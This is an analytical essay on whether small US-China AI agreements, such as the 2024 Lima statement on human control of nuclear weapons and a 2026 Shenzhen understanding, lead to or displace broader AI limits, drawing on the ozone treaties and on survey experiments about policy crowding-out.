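Presidents have little time for any one subject. Biden and Xi's meeting in Lima lasted just under two hours, according to heise online's *USA and China*. The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a transcript of the national security adviser's briefing afterwards, mentions at least a dozen subjects that came up, including Taiwan, North Korean troops in Russia, chip exports, drugs, climate and detained Americans. Split equally, the meeting allowed about ten minutes for each. A sentence that officials had agreed beforehand probably needed less, but presidents could hardly settle a cap on AI training in ten minutes.

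The officials who prepare such meetings are also short of time. In September 2026 a senior official said that Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, were "the point guys on China" and so handled AI as well (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). The two governments discussed AI that month in trade consultations that also covered tariff cuts, new trade and investment councils and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

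Specialists are scarcer still. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that can test AI models and also has authority over national security and diplomacy. Before the May summit, China had suggested an AI channel led by Bessent and its vice finance minister, Liao Min. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reported that expectations were low, partly because neither man's agency specialises in AI. Singer wants American officials to consult AI companies to avoid accidentally revealing trade secrets. This would help but also take time.

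A small deal can take up specialists' time after leaders announce it. In November Christopher LaRoche, whose article EconoTimes cited, warned that the two countries still had no shared criteria for reporting an AI incident, so one of them might mistake a technical failure for an attack. Specialists would have to write those criteria. The Lima statement created no such work because it set up nothing for them to run.

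Concessions are different because a government can trade each one only once. According to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*, the United States cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China within days of the May 2026 summit, although Greer said that chip controls had not been a major topic there. Whatever the reason, Washington could no longer offer those sales in exchange for a limit on AI, though it could still threaten to stop them.

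A deal also needs some support at home. After the May summit, Semafor found that senators did not divide by party over AI talks with China. Andy Kim, a Democrat, was open to them and James Lankford, a Republican, supported them, while Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, expected them to lead to intellectual property theft. A political statement like the one made in Lima avoids this problem because nobody has to vote on it. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and in 1963 President Kennedy had to make promises to the armed forces to win the Senate's consent to a ban on most nuclear tests.

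### More than a year for one sentence

The Lima statement is the best-documented example of how much negotiating time and bargaining power a small AI agreement uses up. Sullivan had announced a larger aim in a 2023 speech. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported that he wanted a global accord barring AI from ever authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision. Biden and Xi had no agreement on this when they met at Woodside, California, that November. In September 2024 China declined to endorse a document from a conference in Seoul that included the principle. Two months later it accepted the principle in the Lima statement, issued jointly with the United States.

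Sullivan says in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. He admits that it may look like "low-hanging fruit", since hardly anyone wants AI to control nuclear weapons. *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) quotes Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, who called it "a low bar to clear" in May 2024.

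Sullivan blames the delay partly on Chinese officials' distrust of any American proposal to reduce risks. McGuire similarly writes that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Russia was the other obstacle. It had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China would openly depart from its partner's position by agreeing with the United States. China may therefore have made a larger diplomatic concession than the United States did, even if neither had to change its plans for nuclear weapons.

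Sullivan's account weakens the idea that rivals can easily agree on bright lines. Beijing took more than a year to accept this one from Washington, even though it was obvious where the line should go. Neither government has said how many meetings the statement took or how many people worked on it, so the total work could have been small. Sullivan also has some reason to stress the difficulty of something he achieved.

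### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

Technical talks took less time to arrange but produced less. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside that their governments should discuss AI risks. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) names the heads of the American delegation as Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Commerce Department officials also attended.

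Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs's translation of China's summary, he brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. McGuire's description of the Chinese team as diplomats is a little too simple, though a diplomat was in charge and the list doesn't show how much the others knew about AI.

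The Americans talked about making AI safe and trustworthy, and raised concerns about its misuse, including by China. The Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to take the lead in governing AI and protested American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both governments called the meeting constructive but announced no agreement, and PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* noted that they published separate summaries.

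American officials had hoped that the dialogue might produce an early promise of human control over nuclear weapons, according to Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*. But Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* reported that the Geneva talks are not thought to have touched on nuclear decisions. If that is right, officials negotiated the Lima sentence somewhere else, and it would be wrong to count all the time and bargaining power used in Geneva toward it. Sullivan took up AI safety with Xi on a visit to China in August.

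Sullivan accepts that Geneva produced no significant results, though he says the two sides identified risks that needed more work. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, is more critical, writing in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. A single prohibition has an advantage because officials can agree on its wording without first resolving their dispute about chips.

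### When a narrow deal is worth its cost

Suppose a narrow deal is worth 1 to a government, a broad deal is worth 50, and negotiating the narrow one costs 0.5. If the narrow deal changes the probability of the broad one by *d*, its net value is:

1 − 0.5 + 50*d*

This is zero when *d* is −0.01. The narrow deal is therefore worth making unless it cuts the chance of the broad deal by more than one percentage point.

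| Effect on the chance of a broad deal | Net value if the narrow talks cost 0.5 | Net value if they cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points lower | −2 | −1.5 |
| 1 point lower | 0 | 0.5 |
| No change | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 point higher | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 points higher | 3 | 3.5 |

Leaving out the time spent on talks adds only half a point to any row, while the effect on later talks accounts for a 5-point difference between the top and bottom rows. Evidence that the Lima statement made a broader agreement even slightly less likely would therefore be a stronger criticism than evidence that it took a year to negotiate.

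Delay can also cancel the gain from a narrow deal. If the broad deal has a 10% chance of happening, its expected value is 5. If the narrow talks postpone it by a year, and that makes it worth a tenth less, the government loses 0.5, which is everything it gained from the narrow deal.

But narrow talks can delay or displace a broad deal only if one was possible. If the chance of a broad deal is below 1%, the narrow deal can't reduce it by a full percentage point, so with these numbers the narrow deal is always worth having. The objection should worry people who think a broad agreement is within reach, but people who believe that rivals will never agree on more than bright lines have no reason to save diplomatic capital for one.

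Nobody can measure a change of one percentage point in the chance of a treaty, so we can't use the rule to determine whether Lima was worth it. The rule is still a reason to consider what the negotiators would otherwise have done. Neither government was proposing a broad AI agreement in November 2024. If Biden and Xi had skipped the subject, they would probably have spent the extra minutes on Taiwan or trade.

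### Building leverage first

Few if any critics of AI red lines explicitly object that they use up diplomatic capital. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), even AI researchers who supported red lines saw problems with them, but the objections were mostly about definitions and timing. One researcher said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that motivated it. Another worried that setting red lines early could hold back useful work.

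McGuire comes closest to the objection about capital because he cares about what Washington could demand later. He thinks China will not accept an effective AI agreement while it believes it can catch up, and he sees three ways to change its mind. The United States could let China have the chips it wants and hope China keeps its promises. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to push the two countries toward an agreement, as the Cuban Missile Crisis pushed Washington and Moscow. Or it could tighten export controls until China is so far behind that it wants limits on American AI.

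He prefers tighter controls. He expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American companies would have. China makes up some of the difference by buying American chips, smuggling them, renting them over the internet and using American technology to make its own chips. If Washington closed these routes, he estimates that the American lead could grow from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then see even modest limits on American AI as a gain. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect more capable American AI to catch it cheating.

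McGuire would accept a dialogue that dealt only with safety, but he objects to trading chips for talks or promises because he thinks Washington will need the chips as leverage. Under the rule, if two years of pressure raised the chance of a broad deal from 2% to 10%, the increase would be worth 4 points, or four times as much as the narrow deal, before subtracting whatever harm came from two more years without limits.

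The argument is mostly about Beijing's willingness, though, and a bigger lead could make Washington less willing. Trump has already cited America's lead as a reason not to slow down. China can also apply pressure. Sullivan points to the severe export controls it placed on rare earths, which chipmakers need, in 2025. A year later, Bessent had to negotiate over rare earths and AI in the same set of meetings.

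American leverage may also weaken while Washington waits. Bessent said, according to Reuters, that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to develop their own chips. If they succeed, permission to buy American chips will be worth much less to them. But if they are many years behind, as he thinks, McGuire's strategy still has time to work.

Pressure may make even small deals harder to reach. An analyst told Asia Times that Washington would not compromise on what China cared about, such as access to technology, and wanted "maximum political gain at minimum cost". He expected the American overture to fade after the midterm elections in early November 2026. Trump and Xi met again about two weeks after the vote, but Chinese officials who share the analyst's suspicion have little reason to do Washington a favour.

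The Lima meeting shows that a government can sometimes keep its leverage and still get a narrow deal. Xi complained there about American chip controls, and Biden defended them. The two presidents then agreed on the nuclear statement, and the United States does not appear to have eased any controls in return.

### Whether agreements create new capital

Defenders of small agreements argue that a success can add to diplomatic capital as well as use it up. It can give officials evidence to use against sceptics at home, and negotiators who have finished one deal know whom to call about the next. Sullivan made a similar case in Lima. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he didn't believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. "You need to start somewhere," he said. He later wrote that the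 statement, which followed a year of talks, mattered because it showed that the two countries could manage risks together while competing.

Talks may also yield enough information to be worth holding. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, as saying that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI. She also suggested that it could expose Chinese vulnerabilities that the United States might exploit. That may persuade American sceptics, but it would reinforce the distrust of Chinese ones, and Chinese officials can use the same meetings to learn about American AI.

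People outside government can do some of the preparation without taking officials' time. Camp and Bachman report that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a joint dialogue on AI and national security for more than five years. The dialogue has produced a glossary of AI terms, which could spare negotiators some arguments about what words mean. But most participants in such unofficial dialogues come from foreign policy or the military, so these dialogues do less to relieve the shortage of technical experts.

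Diplomatic capital can lose its value when a government changes. Biden and Xi had dealt with each other for more than ten years, and Sullivan credited their relationship with helping to steady relations between the two countries. That relationship lost most of its use when Biden left office two months after Lima. Sullivan said he had no assurances that the new administration would carry out the AI agreement. RSIS (2024), a Singapore research institute, had warned after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. The two governments then held no formal discussions of AI risk until 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, and by that time different officials were running American policy.

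## How a narrow agreement can lead to a broader one

Whether a small agreement is worth making depends mainly on whether it is a stepping stone, meaning that it makes a larger agreement more likely or brings it sooner. A larger agreement that comes after a small one isn't necessarily a result of it, because the two may share a cause. For example, governments that grow steadily more afraid of a danger may sign a small agreement and then a large one, but the large one might have come just as soon without the small one.

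Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, write that states sometimes leap from almost no cooperation to a great deal, but more often pass through stages such as non-binding declarations, vague promises and deals among a few countries. An agreement can grow by covering more, adding members or becoming more legally binding.

Abbott and Snidal think states move gradually because they are uncertain about the problem, about each other and about reactions at home. Suppose a government thinks a strict limit on AI is equally likely to gain it 10 points or lose it 12. It expects to lose a point on average, so it refuses. If the government could learn from a small agreement within two years which case was true, it could accept the strict limit in the good case and decline it in the bad one. Its expected gain would then be 5 points (0.5 × 10). This works only if the governments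 exchange information under the small agreement, because a promise alone would not show them which case was true.

### Evidence that a first agreement helped

A small agreement can bring officials into regular contact, so they already have a channel when the next subject comes up. If a broader agreement came about this way, the same offices should appear in both negotiations, and the channel should have stayed open in between.

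Governments can also practise verification on something minor. They learn what inspections reveal and which measurements they trust, so a later agreement should reuse the earlier one's methods or data. Whether scheduled reviews helped strengthen an agreement depends on whether members tightened it through those reviews or at a summit called for other reasons.

A rule can also create supporters at home, because a company that has to obey it may want foreign competitors to obey it too. The best evidence would be a company that opposed the broader agreement before the narrow one was made and lobbied for the broader one afterwards.

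Finally, people who want a broader rule can appeal to the principle behind the narrow one. This is the hardest effect to prove, because anyone can cite a precedent for something they already wanted. The evidence would be more convincing if a reluctant government gave way after others pointed out that it had already accepted the principle.

### Starting with the willing

Many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their founders eventually want. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that this can be rational because a few willing states can make an agreement deep before they admit the others.

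Suppose the strictness of a limit runs from 0, meaning no agreement, to 10. Two founding states prefer 8 and 9, and they agree on 8. A third state prefers 5, but if its only choices are 8 and no agreement, it joins, because 8 is closer to 5 than 0 is. If any change needs every member's consent, the third state cannot then weaken the limit. Had it taken part from the start, it could have held out for 5, which both founders would have preferred to no agreement. This sequence works only if the third state cannot get the benefits of the agreement without joining.

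An agreement may still become shallower as it gains members. Bearce and Eldredge found in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* that the world trade system did less to promote trade among its members as more countries joined. Gilligan (2004) showed in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that theorists had predicted such a trade-off because they assumed that every member must adopt the same policy. If members are allowed to accept different limits, an agreement can often add reluctant states without weakening the limits on the others.

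This strategy is currently a poor fit for AI, because the states most willing to limit advanced AI mostly don't build it and would achieve little by starting alone.

### The ozone treaties

The treaties that protect the ozone layer are the strongest example of a small agreement that grew. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which set up cooperation on the problem but required no concrete action against the chemicals, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*.

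They adopted the Montreal Protocol thirty months later, on 16 September 1987. It froze CFC consumption at its 1986 level and then required two rounds of cuts, totaling 50%. Within five years of signing, its members had replaced that target with a complete phase-out. The dates in the table are for developed countries.

| Year | Agreement | CFCs | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | No limit | No limit |
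| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from mid-1993, 50% cut from mid-1998 | Halons, used in fire extinguishers, frozen from 1992 |
| 1990 | London changes | End by 2000 | Halons and carbon tetrachloride end by 2000, methyl chloroform by 2005 |
| 1992 | Copenhagen changes | End by 1996 | Halons end by 1994, and HCFCs, a common CFC substitute, begin to phase out in 2004 |
| 1997 | Montreal amendment | | Methyl bromide ends by 2005 |
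| 1999 | Beijing amendment | | Tighter controls on HCFCs |
| 2016 | Kigali amendment | | Cuts in HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

The drafters had prepared for this growth. The 1987 text, which the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), gives eliminating the chemicals as the ultimate objective. It requires members to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years afterward, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. It also requires them to report how much of the chemicals they make, import and export, starting with figures for 1986, so every later cut had a baseline.

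For chemicals already on the list, members could tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote, as long as the majority accounted for at least half of total consumption. The tighter limits bound every member, including those that had voted against them. Adding new chemicals required an amendment, which governments had to approve separately. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) noted that new evidence called for stricter controls, but of the two sets of changes from London, only the amendment needed the Community's approval.

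The protocol also made stricter limits the default. The 50% cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

Countries also had reasons to join. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by ten years. By allowing different timetables, the drafters avoided the assumption that Gilligan criticised.

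### What made the cuts deeper

New science gave governments a reason to act. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica shortly after the Vienna Convention, and further data after 1987 showed more damage than expected. The members carried out their scheduled review. Their London decision, reproduced in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), cites the assessments the protocol required. The new limits took effect about eight months later.

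But Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, doubts that science alone drove the process and gives more weight to economics. Cheap substitutes were becoming available, and five companies in four countries dominated CFC production. The United States had partly banned CFCs in spray cans in 1977, and American producers complained that their European competitors had gained an unfair advantage. From 1986 the American companies began to reconsider their opposition to international controls, while the Europeans still resisted. A stepping stone should produce this kind of domestic change, but here it started with an American law rather than the Vienna Convention.

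Economists also disagree about how much the early targets demanded. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, defended their earlier finding that countries' cuts in the late 1980s matched what each would have chosen in its own interest. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that their data were largely estimates, which overstated the cuts compared with the figures countries reported to the United Nations. Murdoch and Sandler replied that policymakers had to rely on the information available at the time. If they are right, the first targets demanded little, and the protocol mattered mostly because its members could easily tighten it.

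The protocol may also have helped to produce the substitutes. Sabel and Victor's *Fixing the Climate* attributes much of the protocol's success to experiments with new technology and the rapid spread of the results. Its technical committees each dealt with one use, such as solvents or refrigeration, and each solution made the next cut cheaper. According to the Brazilian environmental website PlenaMata, the committees brought together regulators, independent researchers and engineers from companies that made or used CFCs, who examined each other's results.

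Climate change, though only a rough comparison, shows that a framework followed by a protocol is not enough. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol with binding cuts in 1997, much as they had for ozone. Yet by 2015 they had moved to voluntary national pledges, and global emissions were still rising. Battistoni, in *We need political not technological innovation*, asks why the lessons of Montreal have done so little for the climate in three decades. Grundmann answers that carbon dioxide comes from activities at the centre of every economy, and that replacing them costs far more than replacing ozone-depleting chemicals.

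So the 1987 protocol probably caused part of what followed. Without it, governments would still have had reasons to cut further, but they would have had to negotiate new terms, agree on a baseline and wait for each country to ratify. The Vienna Convention's effect is less certain. It gave negotiators a secretariat and a set of procedures, but between the two agreements scientists reported the ozone hole and American producers changed their minds, which could explain much of the second agreement.

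### Did Lima lead to Shenzhen?

The US and China may have broadened an agreement once, between the Lima statement of 2024 and the Shenzhen understanding of 2026. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, the agreement grew in only one of the three ways Abbott and Snidal describe, by covering all major military actions and not just nuclear launch. The members are still the same two countries, the commitment is looser, and only one government has vouched for it.

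There is little evidence that Lima caused the later understanding. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that many observers read the Lima statement as a sign that the AI dialogue could extend to broader strategic questions. But the dialogue lapsed after Trump returned to office, so regular contact between officials can't explain much. The Lima statement provided for no inspections or reviews that could have led to Shenzhen, and no company or agency seems to have gained from Lima and then campaigned for a wider rule.

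The principle may have had some influence, since Chinese specialists were still citing the nuclear pledge in May 2026 as something to build on. However, the Reuters report of Bessent's interview, carried by AsiaOne, says he counted the understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip and doesn't mention Lima. That omission proves little, because an official who wants credit for his own president has an obvious reason to leave out a predecessor.

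The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026 is a more plausible cause. Bessent helped lead it from the start and later announced the military understanding. But in May he said the talks aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is a different subject. The wide use of AI in the American war against Iran had also given both governments a new reason to discuss military decisions.

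Lima probably made it slightly easier to agree on human involvement, because Beijing had already accepted a similar principle in a joint statement with Washington. To show more than that, historians would need records of negotiators starting from the Lima wording or using it to overcome an objection, and neither government has published any.

### Building on the nuclear pledge

Just before the May summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed two ways to extend the Lima statement, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. One is to bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and take the principle to the United Nations. The other is to agree on detailed, practical methods for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so he wants China and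 the United States to agree on red lines within those systems.

More members would make the principle harder to abandon, but Russia has opposed similar wording. Adding countries would leave the pledge just as vague about what AI may do before a president decides. Sun's detailed rules would address that gap but would be much harder to negotiate, because each government would have to discuss how its warning and command systems work.

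In the same month, Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, called a sweeping framework unrealistic. As easier preparation, she proposed that the two countries discuss their terminology, compare methods of testing AI and run joint or parallel exercises on AI emergencies. Officials could use such exercises to find out where they disagree about "human control" without describing their real command systems.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants any cooperation to remain open to developing countries, not limited to a few technological powers. That conflicts with deepening an agreement before admitting other countries. The ozone treaties suggest a compromise. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, notes that talks among a small group of countries and chemical companies provided the impetus for the Montreal Protocol, and the final text then gave poorer countries more time to comply.

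#### A definition that can expand

The Center for American Progress recommended that its proposed definition of a "genuine security threat" start narrow so that the two governments could expand it later. The Montreal Protocol's list of chemicals similarly started short and grew.

The idea has some Chinese support, since CCTV asked for a similar distinction in a September post. But Beijing may want the definition to stay narrow. It suspects that Washington uses security as an excuse to limit Chinese technology, and each new danger on the list could justify another American restriction. Cai similarly warned that AI security should not become an all-purpose reason for treating civilian AI, open models or scientific exchange as threats. An expandable definition would therefore be easier to accept if the two governments also promised not to use it to justify certain actions.

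Measurement would also be harder than it was for ozone. Chemists can estimate how much ozone a tonne of CFCs destroys, but no comparable figure exists for an AI system's ability to design a weapon or escape human control.

#### Who would want a broader rule?

AI companies resemble the old CFC producers in some ways. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a student's prize essay that treats Lima as a starting point, estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries hold the most advanced chips and models. It argues that governments can still coordinate such a small group, but that this will get harder as Chinese companies sell more abroad and more developers release models that anyone can run.

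American AI companies have a complaint like the one about spray cans. The Center for American Progress reports that Washington's unpublished vetting system covers American models but exempts open Chinese ones. Companies that face delays at home might want a US–China agreement that imposes the same delays on their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have already endorsed coordinated pacing.

AI companies could also ask Washington to drop the vetting. American CFC producers could benefit from a worldwide phase-out because they had cheap substitutes to sell, but AI companies have nothing comparable to sell in place of more powerful models. A method that made such models much safer at little cost might change this, since a company that had already adopted it would lose little if everyone were required to use it.

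### Designing an agreement to grow

The ozone case suggests several features that make growth easier. The AI agreements between Washington and Beijing have few of them.

| Feature | Montreal Protocol | US–China agreements on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated larger aim | Eliminate the chemicals | Only a general wish for prudent military AI |
| Review dates | 1990, then at least every four years | One date for further talks, but no review of any pledge |
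| Technical body | Expert panels and committees | None announced |
| Shared data | Yearly figures on production and trade | An incident channel without published rules |
| Way to tighten | Two-thirds vote that binds everyone | Both governments must agree again |
| Terms for others | Trade limits for outsiders, extra time for poor countries | None |

These features matter most in combination. The 1963 test ban suggests that a stated aim does little by itself, since its parties also said they sought an end to all nuclear tests. Without a technical body, officials would meet for a review with no new information. The technical body also depends on the review, because otherwise it might produce reports that nobody had to answer.

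The voting rule would not work between two countries, but they could copy the default. For example, they could start with a narrow definition of a genuine security threat and agree that it will expand after a year to include AI help with designing germ weapons, unless both governments object. Either government could then insist on the expansion without reopening the negotiation. A government that feared automatic expansions could refuse to sign, so these would have to be small and known in advance. Germ weapons would be a sensible place to start because both countries have already renounced them.

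## How a narrow agreement can take the place of a broader one

A small agreement can also substitute for a broader one, making it less likely or delaying it. One way it can do this is by reducing the demand for anything more.

Suppose voters count the danger from AI as a loss of 10 points. A broad agreement would remove 8 of those points but slow growth, which voters count as a loss of 7, so a government that follows its voters would sign it. A narrow agreement would remove 2 points with no loss of growth. Once the narrow agreement is in force, the broad one would remove only 6 more points, still for a loss of 7, so the government would turn it down. Nobody has made a mistake, and the voters are better off by their own reckoning, with a net gain of 2 points instead of 1. But 8 points of danger remain instead of 2.

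Now suppose the broad agreement's drawbacks came to only 5 points, so that it would still be worth signing after the narrow one. If voters wrongly believe that the narrow agreement removed 4 points, they will think only 4 are left to gain and reject the broad one. Better information could prevent this kind of displacement but not the first kind.

Leaders have their own reasons to stop at a narrow agreement. They want something to announce after a summit, and a small pledge like the one from Shenzhen is enough. A president who has already taken credit for making military AI safer may gain little from a second, harder deal on the same subject.

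A ban can also push competition into whatever it leaves legal. The naval powers built cruisers after they limited battleships, and the nuclear powers moved their tests underground after 1963. An army that has promised to involve a person in every major attack could spend more on AI that finds targets and ranks the options for that person.

The officers who run such systems and the companies that sell them would then have a reason to oppose a stricter rule. A company that makes its money from what a treaty permits wants the treaty to stay as it is, unlike the American CFC producers, who came to favour wider rules.

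Economists have studied a similar problem with companies that regulate themselves. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical model of firms, activists and regulators, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. This is relevant to AI because the US government has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories police themselves.

### Does a mild policy weaken support for a strict one?

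The best evidence that small measures reduce demand for larger ones comes from climate policy. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) describe six experiments on whether an easy measure makes people less willing to support a painful one, a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The easy measure was a nudge, a policy that steers people without forbidding anything. It would require electricity companies to sign customers up for renewable power unless they opted out.

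In the first experiment, the researchers asked 201 Americans recruited online to imagine that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so anyone who wanted the tax could still have it. Yet support for the tax was 70% in the first group and only 55% in the second.

In some later experiments, everyone considered both policies, but the order varied. Others replaced the climate policies with two retirement policies: an expansion of social security, paid for with higher contributions, and a nudge that enrolled workers in a savings plan.

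| People compared | Strict policy | Support when offered alone or first | Support when the nudge came with it or before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online | Carbon tax, with its costs to households stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online | Carbon tax, with its costs to households stressed | 45% | 26% |
| 409 online | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
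| 401 online | Social security expansion | 59% | 41% |
| 321 policy school graduates | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| 320 policy school graduates | Social security expansion | 64% | 54% |
| 379 online | Carbon tax | 70% | 60% |

Each of the four drops of 10 points or less could be due to chance, but support fell every time, and the climate results together leave little doubt that the effect was real.

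Hagmann and colleagues tested whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. When they offered some participants the carbon tax alongside the retirement nudge, support for the tax stayed at 44%, so a nudge displaced the tax only when both addressed the same problem. The displacement also ran only from the easy policy to the hard one, since considering the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge.

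The researchers also found two ways to remove the effect. When they told people that the nudge would reduce emissions only slightly, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who considered the nudge first without this information. When they instead pointed out that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, 73% supported the tax. Neither explanation made the nudge noticeably less popular. Much of the displacement therefore seems to have been the mistaken kind, in which people hoped that a painless policy would achieve most of the reduction in emissions.

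### Other experiments, for and against

In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, Werfel (2017) ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, where many households had cut their electricity use after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. He asked a random group to report the energy-saving steps they had taken. These people were then less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among those who had done more. Werfel's explanation is that the reminder made people feel enough progress had been made.

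A New Zealand study, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown, 2022), had a similar result. It surveyed owners of small rural properties, 1,846 of them according to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*. Some read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home, while the rest read nothing. The reading reduced support for national climate policy and was less likely to reduce support for pest control to protect wildlife. This again suggests that action on a problem mostly displaces support for other action on the same problem.

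But *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, one of which was that the researchers described the policy as costing individuals rather than industry. The most visible costs of a limit on advanced AI would fall on a few large companies, so a small AI agreement might reduce support for a broader one less than a green energy nudge reduced support for climate policy.

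How people understand the small step also seems to matter. A review of this research, *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021), recommends presenting the step as part of a larger goal. The Montreal Protocol did this, but the Shenzhen understanding has no stated goal beyond the pledge.

### From survey answers to governments

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on arms control or AI agreements. A pollster could do so cheaply by telling half of a sample about the Shenzhen understanding and then asking everyone whether they support a treaty limiting the training of advanced AI. With about 800 people, the poll would have a good chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 50%.

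Even if the results were clear, survey answers would still differ greatly from government decisions. The participants in these studies made hypothetical choices within a few minutes and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Officials work on a subject for years, with specialists and lobbyists who know what an agreement leaves out. A participant who wanted a carbon tax only had to select it, but a government also needs its rival's consent.

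Expertise may protect officials less than one would hope. Hagmann and colleagues also found the effect among the policy school graduates, over half of whom had held a job that influenced public policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) tested voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

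That condition matters for AI. A voluntary code followed by only some American laboratories would probably reassure few people, but one backed by both Washington and Beijing would cover most of the companies building the most advanced systems, so it could look like a complete solution even if it required very little. The backing and coverage that make a two-power deal useful could also make it more likely to displace a stricter one.

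Public opinion also influences treaties less than taxes. Xi doesn't face competitive elections, and neither president seems to have felt much pressure from voters for an AI treaty. A narrow agreement is therefore more likely to displace a broader one through public opinion in Washington than in Beijing, and more likely to do so when Congress is considering a specific proposal.

### Chip restrictions in the week of the summit

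In November 2026 the United States restricted China's access to AI chips the same week it reached the Shenzhen understanding. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad computing power that they could not legally buy. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

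Under the rule, data centres need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the US government considers likely smuggling routes, though buyers headquartered in the United States can be exempt.

A critic could see this as displacement, because the two presidents agreed on a reassuring-sounding rule about human involvement while the contest over computing power became harsher. Such a critic would take Bessent's remark that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" as an admission that it did not address the main danger.

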